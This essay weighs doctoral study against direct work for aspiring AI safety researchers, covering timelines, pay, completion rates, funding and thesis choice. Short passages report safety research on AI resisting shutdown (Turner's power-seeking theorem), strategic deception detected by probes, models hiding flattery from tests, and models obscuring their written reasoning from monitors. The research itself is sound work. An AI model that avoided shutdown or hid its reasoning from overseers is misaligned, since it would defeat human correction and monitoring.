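In early 2023, Lawsen quoted a forecast that gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI before August 2024. AGI did not arrive by then. He did not name the question, but it was probably Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. In February 2025, forecasters there gave a 25 per cent chance of such a system by Christmas, with a median of October 2027. Six months later, the 25 per cent date was 9 January 2026 and the median was April 2027. Both 25 per cent dates passed without such a system, and by July 2026 the median was August 2028, about 13 months later than the median Lawsen had seen.

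These misses are weak evidence against the forecasters. Even if the forecasts of early 2023 and February 2025 had been exactly right, there was a 56 per cent chance (0.75 × 0.75) of passing both dates without such a system. The question is still open, but that doesn't mean AI progressed slowly. Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, and part of the delay may come from the particular tests the question requires.

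By December 2026, someone who started an American doctorate in September 2023 has probably finished her courses and passed her qualifying examination, and she has had time to publish several papers. If she takes the median 5.7 years that NCSES reports, she will graduate around May 2029. If there is a 50 per cent chance that AI able to do most knowledge work will arrive by the end of 2032, and the yearly risk is constant, she has about a 75 per cent chance of graduating before it arrives.

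Someone who finished a bachelor's degree in 2023 and skipped the PhD has had time for a three-month fellowship, a one-year extension of it and, if a safety team hired her, more than two years on that team. Marius Hobhahn built up Apollo Research in the same period, but he already had a PhD, so a new graduate would probably not have done as much.

With the inputs used above, the person in direct work leads the doctoral student by 3.25 units to 1.6. This early lead was certain, because a doctorate's benefits can only come later. On the same inputs, the doctoral student will overtake her in September 2034 if transformative AI hasn't arrived by then, so we can't tell from the past three years who chose better.

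### What a slow world costs someone who skipped the doctorate

If transformative AI takes 20 years, the person who skipped the doctorate will almost certainly not become a professor or supervise doctoral students, and she may advance more slowly in a few other careers.

The loss of skills is harder to see. A reader who replied to Lawsen had avoided a PhD a few years earlier, largely because industry paid more, and had since become an independent researcher. The reader wanted to work with academics, do more rigorous research and publish more, but found all of this harder without the degree. Learning what doctoral students typically learn took a lot of initiative, and the reader worried that having less credibility would hinder some plans. The reader still thought the choice worthwhile because it left them free to learn only the skills useful for alignment.

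A company job can narrow a person's skills in a different way. After ten years she may know one company's tools and models very well but have little practice choosing research questions. If the company kept her best work secret, she can't show it to another employer or an admissions committee. The 1.5 multiplier is for a job of roughly this kind. An excellent mentor and some projects of her own could bring the multiplier close to 1, so she would lose very little even if transformative AI is slow to arrive.

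### Going back to university later

She could also correct the mistake by doing the doctorate later. Lawsen noted that it is easier to drop out of a PhD than to get into one, which is a reason to start now and leave if timelines shorten. But he also saw a reason to act as if timelines are short. Someone who learns that AGI is further away than she thought still has time to change her plans, but it is too late to switch once AGI has arrived. He wasn't sure which reason was stronger.

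The example shows roughly how much of the loss a later doctorate would make up. If she works for two years before starting one, she produces 3 units in the fast case and 23.5 in the slow one. Her regret is 1 unit either way, at most 25 per cent of the best result. If she works for four years first, she loses nothing in the fast case and produces 22.5 units in the slow one, a regret of 2 units or 8 per cent. Each year of waiting reduces her output in the slow case by half a unit, so after nine years the doctorate would no longer be worth starting.

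That makes working first look very good, but it assumes that a university will admit her, that she will learn as much at 26 as at 22, and that she will still want to go.

Admission may be harder by then. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* reports that applications from American residents to the departments it follows rose by 44 per cent between 2022 and 2025, and applications from abroad by 88 per cent. New computer science enrolments fell by 15 per cent in 2025. American residents received roughly one offer for every seven applications that year. An applicant's chance of getting in somewhere is higher than one in seven, because most people apply to several departments. Some of the growth in applications may also come from people sending more each.

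*Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, says many people who return to academia after working have lost touch with the professors who could advise them and struggle to find anyone to write a strong reference. But they have often learned things at work that make them productive researchers. Since 2021 the National Science Foundation has run a programme for them called CSGrad4US, which offers American citizens, nationals and permanent residents a year of mentoring and a three-year fellowship. The programme is small. By autumn 2023, 71 fellows had enrolled in a doctorate, and the 2024 round offered up to 70 awards. It may not be available in 2030, given how much federal science funding has changed since 2025.

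A student who works on safety research, publishes some of it and stays in touch with a professor or two would avoid most of these problems. If a department admits her in 2027, she could also ask it to hold her place for a year, as the National Academies recommends.

Some people do return for a PhD after working. In 2018, the median time to a computing doctorate was 8.2 years from the bachelor's degree and 7.8 years from the start of graduate school. By 2023, those figures were 8.6 and 7 years, and the National Academies thinks the wider gap could reflect people who worked in between. Age is not much of an obstacle. The median age of new computer science doctorates in 2024 was 30.5, and the student would finish at about 32 if she started after four years of work.

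### The pay cut

For someone returning to graduate school, money may be a bigger obstacle than admission. According to the Computing Research Association's *Graduate Support*, the median research assistant at an American computer science department received about $27,400 for nine months in 2025–26, and the median student on a full fellowship received $34,000. Private universities paid research assistants about $39,000, compared with $26,000 at public ones. At the same monthly rate through the summer, the median research assistant would receive about $36,500 a year.

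The National Academies, citing the job site ZipRecruiter, puts the average starting salary of a new computer science graduate at $107,500. That is about $71,000 a year more than the research assistant earns, or roughly $400,000 over 5.7 years before tax. The estimate leaves out pay rises and retirement benefits, which doctoral students don't get. An Anthropic fellow in mid-2026 earned about $65,000 in four months, which the research assistant would need 21 months to earn.

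Someone who returns to a PhD after four years at a company gives up more income, because her salary will have risen. She may also have a family by then. The National Academies says that even the highest stipends provide a reasonable standard of living only for a single student with no dependants, and that many programmes lack benefits such as parental leave. Savings from the job would help, but to build them she has to live on much less than she earns, which is harder at 26 than she is likely to expect at 22.

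### When the doctorate does not suit her

The figures so far assume that the doctorate makes her 1.5 times as productive, a guess that could be as wrong as the forecast. If she finishes it and is no more productive than the job would have made her, she loses 2.75 units, whether AI arrives in six years or in 20. If she skips a doctorate that would have doubled her productivity, she loses 11.75 units in the slow case, or 37 per cent of the best result. In that case, she can therefore lose far more by misjudging how well a doctorate suits her than the 4.5 units in the table.

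She may also not finish the PhD. The Council of Graduate Schools (2008) found that 41 per cent of computer science doctoral students had completed the degree within ten years, against 57 per cent of doctoral students in all fields. The Computing Research Association's *Time to Degree in Computing* (2014), which uses data from the same project, reports that about 51 per cent had left within ten years and 25 per cent within two, compared with 27 and 15 per cent in engineering. These students began in the 1990s at only 15 universities, and the association warns that the dot-com boom may have drawn many of them away.

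More recent completion rates are higher. At the University of California, 75 per cent of engineering and computer science doctoral students were still enrolled after four years, and 67 per cent of those who entered between 2009 and 2014 had graduated within eight years. A student starting in 2027 might reasonably assume a one-in-three chance of not finishing, then adjust for what she knows about herself and her adviser. The older figures may be less outdated than they look, though, because AI companies now draw students away much as internet companies did in the 1990s.

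Not finishing the PhD sets her back less than one might expect. If she leaves after two years and takes the safety job she could have had at the start, she produces 3 units in the fast case and 19 in the slow one, in each case 1 unit fewer than if she had started in that job. A one-in-three chance of this reduces the doctorate's expected advantage in the slow case from 4.5 units to 2.7. Leaving in the fifth year is worse, because by then she has given up nearly as much direct work as if she had finished but gets only part of the benefit. Some of the people in these statistics left for a job they preferred, so their leaving was not much of a failure.

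### Health and security

Wehner's *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* describes how a doctorate can go wrong for a capable student. On top of the isolation and slow feedback, reviewers may reject a good paper more than once, or another group may publish the same result first. Wehner was unhappy and unproductive, stopped believing his work had an impact, and left. He thinks poor mental health also damages a person's later work. In the model, that would lower the multiplier as well as making the student miserable for several years.

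Surveys suggest that his problems are common. Nature's *How money, politics and technology are redefining the PhD experience in 2025* (2025) found that satisfaction among 3,785 doctoral students around the world had recovered from its pandemic low, but that harassment and inadequate supervision were still widespread. In the Council of Graduate Schools' *CLEAR STEM Doctoral Supports 1.0* (2026), 43.6 per cent of doctoral students in science and engineering either didn't know where to go for help when they fell behind or felt that the help was inadequate. Neither survey shows that a doctorate makes people ill, because neither compared doctoral students with similar people in other jobs.

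There is much less evidence about burnout in direct work. AI safety organisations don't seem to have published comparable surveys of their staff, so it is unclear whether burnout is more or less common there than in a university lab. One reason to worry is that a person who believes she has a year left to make a difference may work hours that she could not keep up for ten. If her forecast proves too short, she will be exhausted in the years when she expected to be most useful.

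Job security is easier to compare. Doctoral offers often promise three or four years of funding if the student makes good progress. That is less than the median time to finish, and funding for the remaining time usually depends on the adviser's grants. But it is much longer than a fellowship. Even with an extension, a fellowship ends after about 15 months, and the fellow must then compete for a job. Independent researchers have the least security, and Wehner thinks most of them struggle. A permanent post on a safety team pays far better than any of these, but OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how quickly a company can end one.

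## Can a doctorate be shortened, left early or made to pay off sooner?

A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 loses the most if it runs its full length on a topic unrelated to safety. She can often avoid this by spending less time away from full-time safety work or doing more safety work during the degree. She can apply without committing, leave early, choose a shorter degree, spend part of it at a company, or pick a thesis that other people can use before she graduates.

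### Applying before deciding

*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, which Bilal Chughtai published at the end of November 2024 as a junior safety researcher, argues for applying while undecided. Someone who applied that December could start in September 2025, while someone who didn't would have to wait until September 2026. Applicants could still turn the place down nine months after applying, by which time their views and job prospects might have changed. Chughtai wrote mainly for people who had finished a fellowship such as MATS and had no good plan for what came next. He took no position on whether people with other competitive options should accept an offer.

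Chughtai estimated that applying takes at least a few days of full-time work, and up to a few weeks for a careful round of many applications, with fees of about $80 each. A commenter added that most of the effort goes into the first application, so anyone who sends one should probably send many. *My Ph.D. Application Experience* describes a much longer process, which involved taking months to settle on a list of departments, preparing materials from August to December 2025, and applying to 19 departments. At $80 each, those applications would cost about $1,500.

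On 5 December, the student in the example has ten days until the application deadlines at Stony Brook and Vanderbilt. A reader of Chughtai's post who had about two weeks thought applying in that time was nearly impossible, because two chatbots had estimated that a single application would take 37 to 59 hours. Others called those estimates far too high, and one had applied in two weeks and received an offer. They agreed that references are the hard part. One suggested sending each referee notes on specific things the applicant had done, or a rough draft letter to edit. The reader wrote to three possible referees, and two soon agreed.

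Suppose applying takes a candidate two weeks and she has a one-in-three chance of using an offer. Applying is then worthwhile if the place would be worth more to her than six weeks of work. For someone with no other plan for autumn 2027, it almost certainly would be. Someone who already has an offer from a safety team, and would take it whatever a university offered, gains nothing by applying. She might do better spending the two weeks on a project with a safety researcher who could later write her a reference.

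Her offer may also expire sooner than she expects. According to *Grad School Admissions* (2025), the 15 April deadline for answering offers isn't binding, and many universities ignored it in the 2025 round. A department could therefore press her for an answer before she hears from a company or a fellowship. If nothing works out that spring, she can still apply for European PhD posts, which professors advertise throughout the year.

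Chughtai says that a student can accept a place and decide in September whether to start, though he recommends being open with the adviser. A late withdrawal can leave a professor without the student a grant was meant to pay for, and another applicant may have lost the place. Deferring for a year is fairer, if the department agrees.

His own case supports the argument. He had applied a year earlier, after a safety research programme and about a year of technical safety work, without knowing whether he wanted a PhD. He received a few good offers and became more interested in going, but still thought he might not. Five weeks after the post, he wrote in *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab* that he was about to start work on a company safety team.

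He doesn't seem to have changed his mind about PhDs when he took the job. His January post still describes a PhD as a uniquely good place to develop research taste, though he concedes there that if timelines are short, an idea from outside the companies may come too late to matter. A comment on his LessWrong page linked to the post again in August 2025, and none of the posts listed under his username, bilalchughtai, up to June 2026 has a title suggesting he revised it. But he had safety experience when he applied, so he was better placed than a new graduate to find something better while holding a PhD offer.

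### Leaving before the end

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has no PhD, told Wiblin in July 2025 that people are wrong to assume they need to finish one. He sees a doctorate as a place to gain skills, so he thinks a student should leave if she gets a research job at a serious organisation and expects it to go better than the PhD.

Nanda had just persuaded Josh Engels to leave his PhD "a few years early", and admitted that he was very biased, since he was the one hiring. Engels had been studying the inner workings of language models in Max Tegmark's group at MIT, according to MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)*. At Google DeepMind, during years he would otherwise have spent finishing his degree, he helped write a 2026 research update that traced most of the safety-relevant properties of Google's Gemini models to a single cause in their training.

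Collin Burns made a similar move. He was in the second year of a doctorate at Berkeley when he published a well-known alignment paper in December 2022, and a year later he was the first author of an OpenAI study on whether weak AI models can supervise stronger ones. Wehner, by contrast, left because he was unhappy, but he also stayed in the field.

These cases are a poor guide to how most people fare after leaving, because students who quit and can't find a safety job are rarely written about. Engels and Burns also had strong papers before they left. A student who leaves with nothing published has to explain the gap to employers without any papers to show for it.

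A PhD student in the United States who leaves early can usually take a master's degree if she has finished the required courses and, in some departments, an examination or project. The student in the example would probably reach that point around the spring of 2029. A master's makes leaving early look ordinary to an employer, and it helps a foreign graduate with her visa. Students in continental Europe normally have a master's before they begin, so those who leave early get no new degree.

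She could also ask for a leave of absence, which Nanda says is often easy to get for a year. Her stipend stops, and a foreign student may lose the right to stay unless she arranges another visa first, but she can return to the PhD if the job goes badly. Students who take leave often don't return, though. *I dropped out of my PhD* is by a student who took leave to found a start-up and could return in theory, but doesn't plan to.

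Chughtai warns that leaving may also upset the adviser and harm the safety community, presumably because a professor who has lost one student to a safety team may hesitate to accept the next. He adds that this is a problem with enterprising students in general. A student who leaves can limit the damage by giving notice early and finishing the paper that other people depend on.

### Fixing a review date

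Before starting his doctorate, Wehner committed to reconsidering it later and being prepared to leave. He left when the time came, and he says in *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* that the early commitment helped him decide. He thinks many students who should quit stay because leaving feels like failing or letting people down. A student who sets a date for reconsidering has to think about leaving even if nothing has gone wrong.

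The end of the second year, in summer 2029, is a good time for the student in the example to decide whether to stay. By then she should be close to a master's and know whether her adviser is helping, and she will have had time to finish a paper. She could write down in advance what would make her leave, such as having no usable result on safety or getting a job offer with a better mentor.

Her timelines will probably have changed by then as well, but that alone justifies leaving only if they have changed a lot. In the earlier example, she does half as much for safety during a 5.5-year doctorate as she would in a job, and 1.5 times as much afterwards. Suppose that at the two-year mark, transformative AI will arrive in either two more years or 18. If she leaves and it arrives in two, she gains the equivalent of one year's work in a job. If it arrives in 18, she loses 5.5 years' worth. Leaving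 is therefore better only if she thinks the chance of the early date is above 85 per cent.

That assumes her first two years taught her nothing she could use in a job. If they made her 18 per cent more productive, a proportional share of the full gain for two of the 5.5 years, the threshold falls to about 62 per cent. A good job offer changes the result much more than a new forecast does. If she would learn as much in the job as in the rest of the doctorate, she does better to leave on either date.

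### Shorter and mixed doctorates

A shorter British doctorate mostly suits people who already have a master's degree, and funding rules further limit who can take one. The AcademicJobs listing *Privacy and security risks in large language models* advertises a British project with funding for up to 3.5 years. The tax-free stipend was £20,780 for 2025/26 and rises every year. British and EU students are eligible, but the university warns that funding for most other international students is very limited, so an American would struggle to pay for the degree.

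Britain also has Centres for Doctoral Training, which admit students in groups and teach them partly together. A commenter under Chughtai's post listed five that were relevant to AI, including one in safe and trusted AI at King's College London, and put the acceptance rate at about 10 per cent. A centre's name doesn't determine what each student researches. The King's students profiled on Safe and Trusted AI's page *Nathalie Kirch* work on subjects ranging from the inner workings of neural networks to software engineering. Someone considering a centre should read a few of its recent theses and check that it is still admitting students.

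In an industrial doctorate, a company helps set the research problem. The University of Bristol advertised a fully funded one with Toshiba Europe on making generative AI trustworthy and predictable enough for industrial use. A student would learn what real users need, which many academics never find out. But a factory operator mainly wants a system that doesn't make mistakes, and it isn't clear how much work on reliability would help with a system that pursues its own aims. Unless the partner is an AI developer or evaluator, the student should probably count only part of the work as safety research.

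An internship lets a doctoral student work on a safety team without leaving the degree. In June 2026, LMU Munich's *Timo Kaufmann at Google DeepMind as a Student Researcher* (2026) reported that one of the university's doctoral students had begun six months on Google DeepMind's Amplified Oversight team, which studies how people can reliably supervise AI as it becomes more capable than they are. An internship also lets the student and the employer try working together before either commits to a permanent job.

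Internships can shorten the wait for useful work if they don't delay the degree. With a median of six years to transformative AI, an American doctorate has a break-even multiplier of 1.44 if the student produces half as much as she would in a job. Two six-month internships at full output, fitted into the same 5.5 years, reduce it to about 1.36. If they instead push graduation back by a year, it rises to about 1.47, slightly worse than with no internships, because the year of full output doesn't make up for the delay. The internships could still be worth it for what she learns or for a job offer that follows.

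Summer fellowships are easier to combine with a PhD. Pivotal's summer 2026 programme, which included weekly meetings with a mentor, ran in London from 29 June to 28 August, so a student could attend without missing a term. Pivotal also funds strong projects for up to six more months, but that would be much harder to combine with a degree.

Some people do a fellowship before a PhD, and LASR Labs reports that some of its alumni now do safety research in PhD programmes. Wehner recommends doing an internship, a fellowship or a job first, because it can show a person what she wants from a doctorate and whether she needs one. Applicants can still win places after working, though work experience doesn't guarantee admission. *Reflections of a Pinoy applying to CS PhD programs abroad* (2025) describes how its Filipino author, who had worked in language technology, won places in the United States and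 Canada. It also reports that new students in the field commonly had first-author papers at top conferences before they began, so a few years on a company team that publishes nothing could hurt an application.

Some British universities let students study part-time. Suppose a student splits her week evenly between a safety job and a doctorate, which then takes seven years instead of 3.5. She does more safety work along the way than a full-time student, but waits twice as long for the full benefit of the training.

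| Path | Years until full-time safety work | Safety output meanwhile, as a share of a job's | Break-even multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| American doctorate on an unrelated topic | 5.5 | 0 | 1.9 |
| American doctorate, partly on safety | 5.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| American doctorate with a safety thesis from the first spring | 5.5 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Part-time British doctorate beside a safety job | 7 | 0.75 | 1.3 |
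| Full-time British doctorate after a master's | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| American doctorate, left after two years | 2 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The last row overstates the value of leaving early. It assumes she produces half as much as she would in a job, which is generous because courses take up much of the first two years. If she produces only a quarter as much, the multiplier she needs rises to 1.2. She would also learn less in two years than in 5.5. If the full doctorate makes her 1.5 times as productive and the gain builds up evenly, leaving after two years is worth 4 per cent more than direct work and finishing is worth 3 per cent more, a difference she would hardly notice. But if most of the gain comes in the later years, when students run their own projects, she would miss most of it by leaving after two.

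### Choosing a thesis

The three full-length American doctorates in the table differ only in how much safety work the student does before she graduates, which depends largely on her topic. In three well-known cases, doctoral students produced safety research that other people used before the students left university or soon after.

In Burns's second-year paper, he and his colleagues gave a language model yes-or-no questions, each one twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They then trained a simple probe on the model's internal activity to give the two versions opposite truth values, without showing it any correct answers. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was about 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly. All the models were small enough for a university to use.

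The method didn't last. A year later, researchers at Google DeepMind showed that it tends to find whatever feature is most prominent in the model, which may not be what the model knows. But several generations of models later, researchers are still studying whether people can detect a model's deception from its internal activity. bilalchughtai's list of posts includes a February 2025 paper on detecting strategic deception with probes and a December 2025 paper on the difficulty of evaluating such detectors.

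Alex Turner's thesis, which he finished at Oregon State University in 2022, needed hardly any computing. Its best-known result is a theorem that, in many environments, the best policy for most goals keeps more options open, which often means not letting anyone switch the agent off. New models can't make the theorem false, but it can become less relevant because trained AI systems aren't perfect optimisers, as Turner has acknowledged. He published the main results before he graduated, so other researchers didn't have to wait for the thesis.

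Engels is the most recent case. In 2024 he and his colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points on a circle, a more complicated shape than many researchers had assumed. They studied models of up to about 8 billion parameters and presented the paper at a leading conference in 2025. The result is less directly relevant to safety than the other two, but it showed that Engels could work out what happens inside a model. Nanda says Engels's work had already convinced him when he recruited Engels.

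All three chose problems that a university could afford. That has become more important because work that depends on scale keeps moving to well-funded company labs, according to *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?*, written by a doctoral student who has trained models on anything from one GPU to hundreds. A student whose topic needs hundreds of GPUs every month depends on a company's willingness to provide them, and company staff may run the same experiment first.

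A research question about one model becomes less interesting when the next model comes out. A paper on whether this year's best chatbot flatters its users is worth writing if it can be published within months. A student could spend years studying how a developer can tell whether training has removed flattery or only hidden it from the tests, and she can test her ideas on each new open-weight model. It also helps to start with the part of a project most likely to fail. If the idea depends on a probe working across several models, she should try it on the second model in the first month.

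Even a good topic can go out of date before the student arrives. In May 2026 the University of Cambridge (2026) advertised a safety doctorate, *PhD Studentship in Monitoring and Increasing LLM Safety*, on the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Its first aims are to make that reasoning a truer account of how the model reached its answer and to prevent models from hiding their real reasoning inside it. A paper posted the same month under Chughtai's username reported that training a model on documents about monitoring can lead it to obscure its reasoning. If developers adopt designs in which models no longer reason in words, much of the topic could disappear.

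Cambridge planned for this by fixing only the first year and a half, which the student spends on one of two preset projects. The student, supervisor and funder then decide together what to investigate next. Any student can copy the arrangement by aiming for one complete, usable result in the first 18 months or so and leaving the rest of the thesis open. If transformative AI arrives or a better job comes along in the third year, she will already have contributed something.

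### Choosing an adviser

In practice, much of this depends on the adviser. Nanda says that managing researchers well is a different skill from doing good research, and that the most famous supervisors are often the worst because they have no time. Wehner, like Gleave, advises talking to the supervisor's students. He also advises applicants to ask, before accepting, whether the supervisor already has a plan for them and how often the supervisor rejects students' ideas. He warns against places with no other safety researchers nearby, because students there get less help in choosing useful questions.

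A student who wants her research to help with safety also needs an adviser who cares about it. She can check how many of the adviser's last ten papers deal with a safety problem, and ask what past students on safety topics went on to do. An adviser who mentions safety only to win a grant may lose interest when the grant ends.

Commenters on Chughtai's post thought the University of California, Berkeley, has historically had the most people working on existential risk from AI, and also recommended Toronto and the universities around Boston. Chughtai suggested finding advisers with similar interests before considering universities. Another reader recommended a database run by the organisation Arkose, which lists professors with open positions and can be filtered to those seeking doctoral students. This advice dates from late 2024, and some of the professors may since have left for companies.

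### Who pays for a safety doctorate

Private funding for safety doctorates exists, but students have to look for it. Coefficient Giving pays for the Cambridge studentship, which covers fees and living costs and was open to students from any country. The student in the example has missed its deadline of 30 July 2026, but the money came from a broader programme for technical safety research, and she can ask potential advisers whether they have applied for similar grants. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, has also run a PhD fellowship for research on existential risk from AI, which fellows renewed each year with a short progress report. Its deadlines have usually fallen in the autumn, and she would have to check whether it will accept applications for 2028.

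UK Research and Innovation, the British government's research funder, supports many of the doctoral training centres and sets the stipend rate that other British studentships often follow. Its funding isn't reserved for safety, so students have to find a relevant topic and supervisor.

The kind of funding affects how easily a student can change direction. If her adviser's grant pays her, changing advisers usually means finding new money, and the grant may commit her to its subject. A personal fellowship usually goes with her, so she can more easily leave a bad adviser without quitting the doctorate. Money from a safety funder helps keep the topic relevant but can also restrict her. At Cambridge, Coefficient Giving has a say in what the student works on after the first 18 months. A student who thinks the main safety funders are backing the wrong research would do better with a personal fellowship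 or an ordinary teaching post, even if it pays less.
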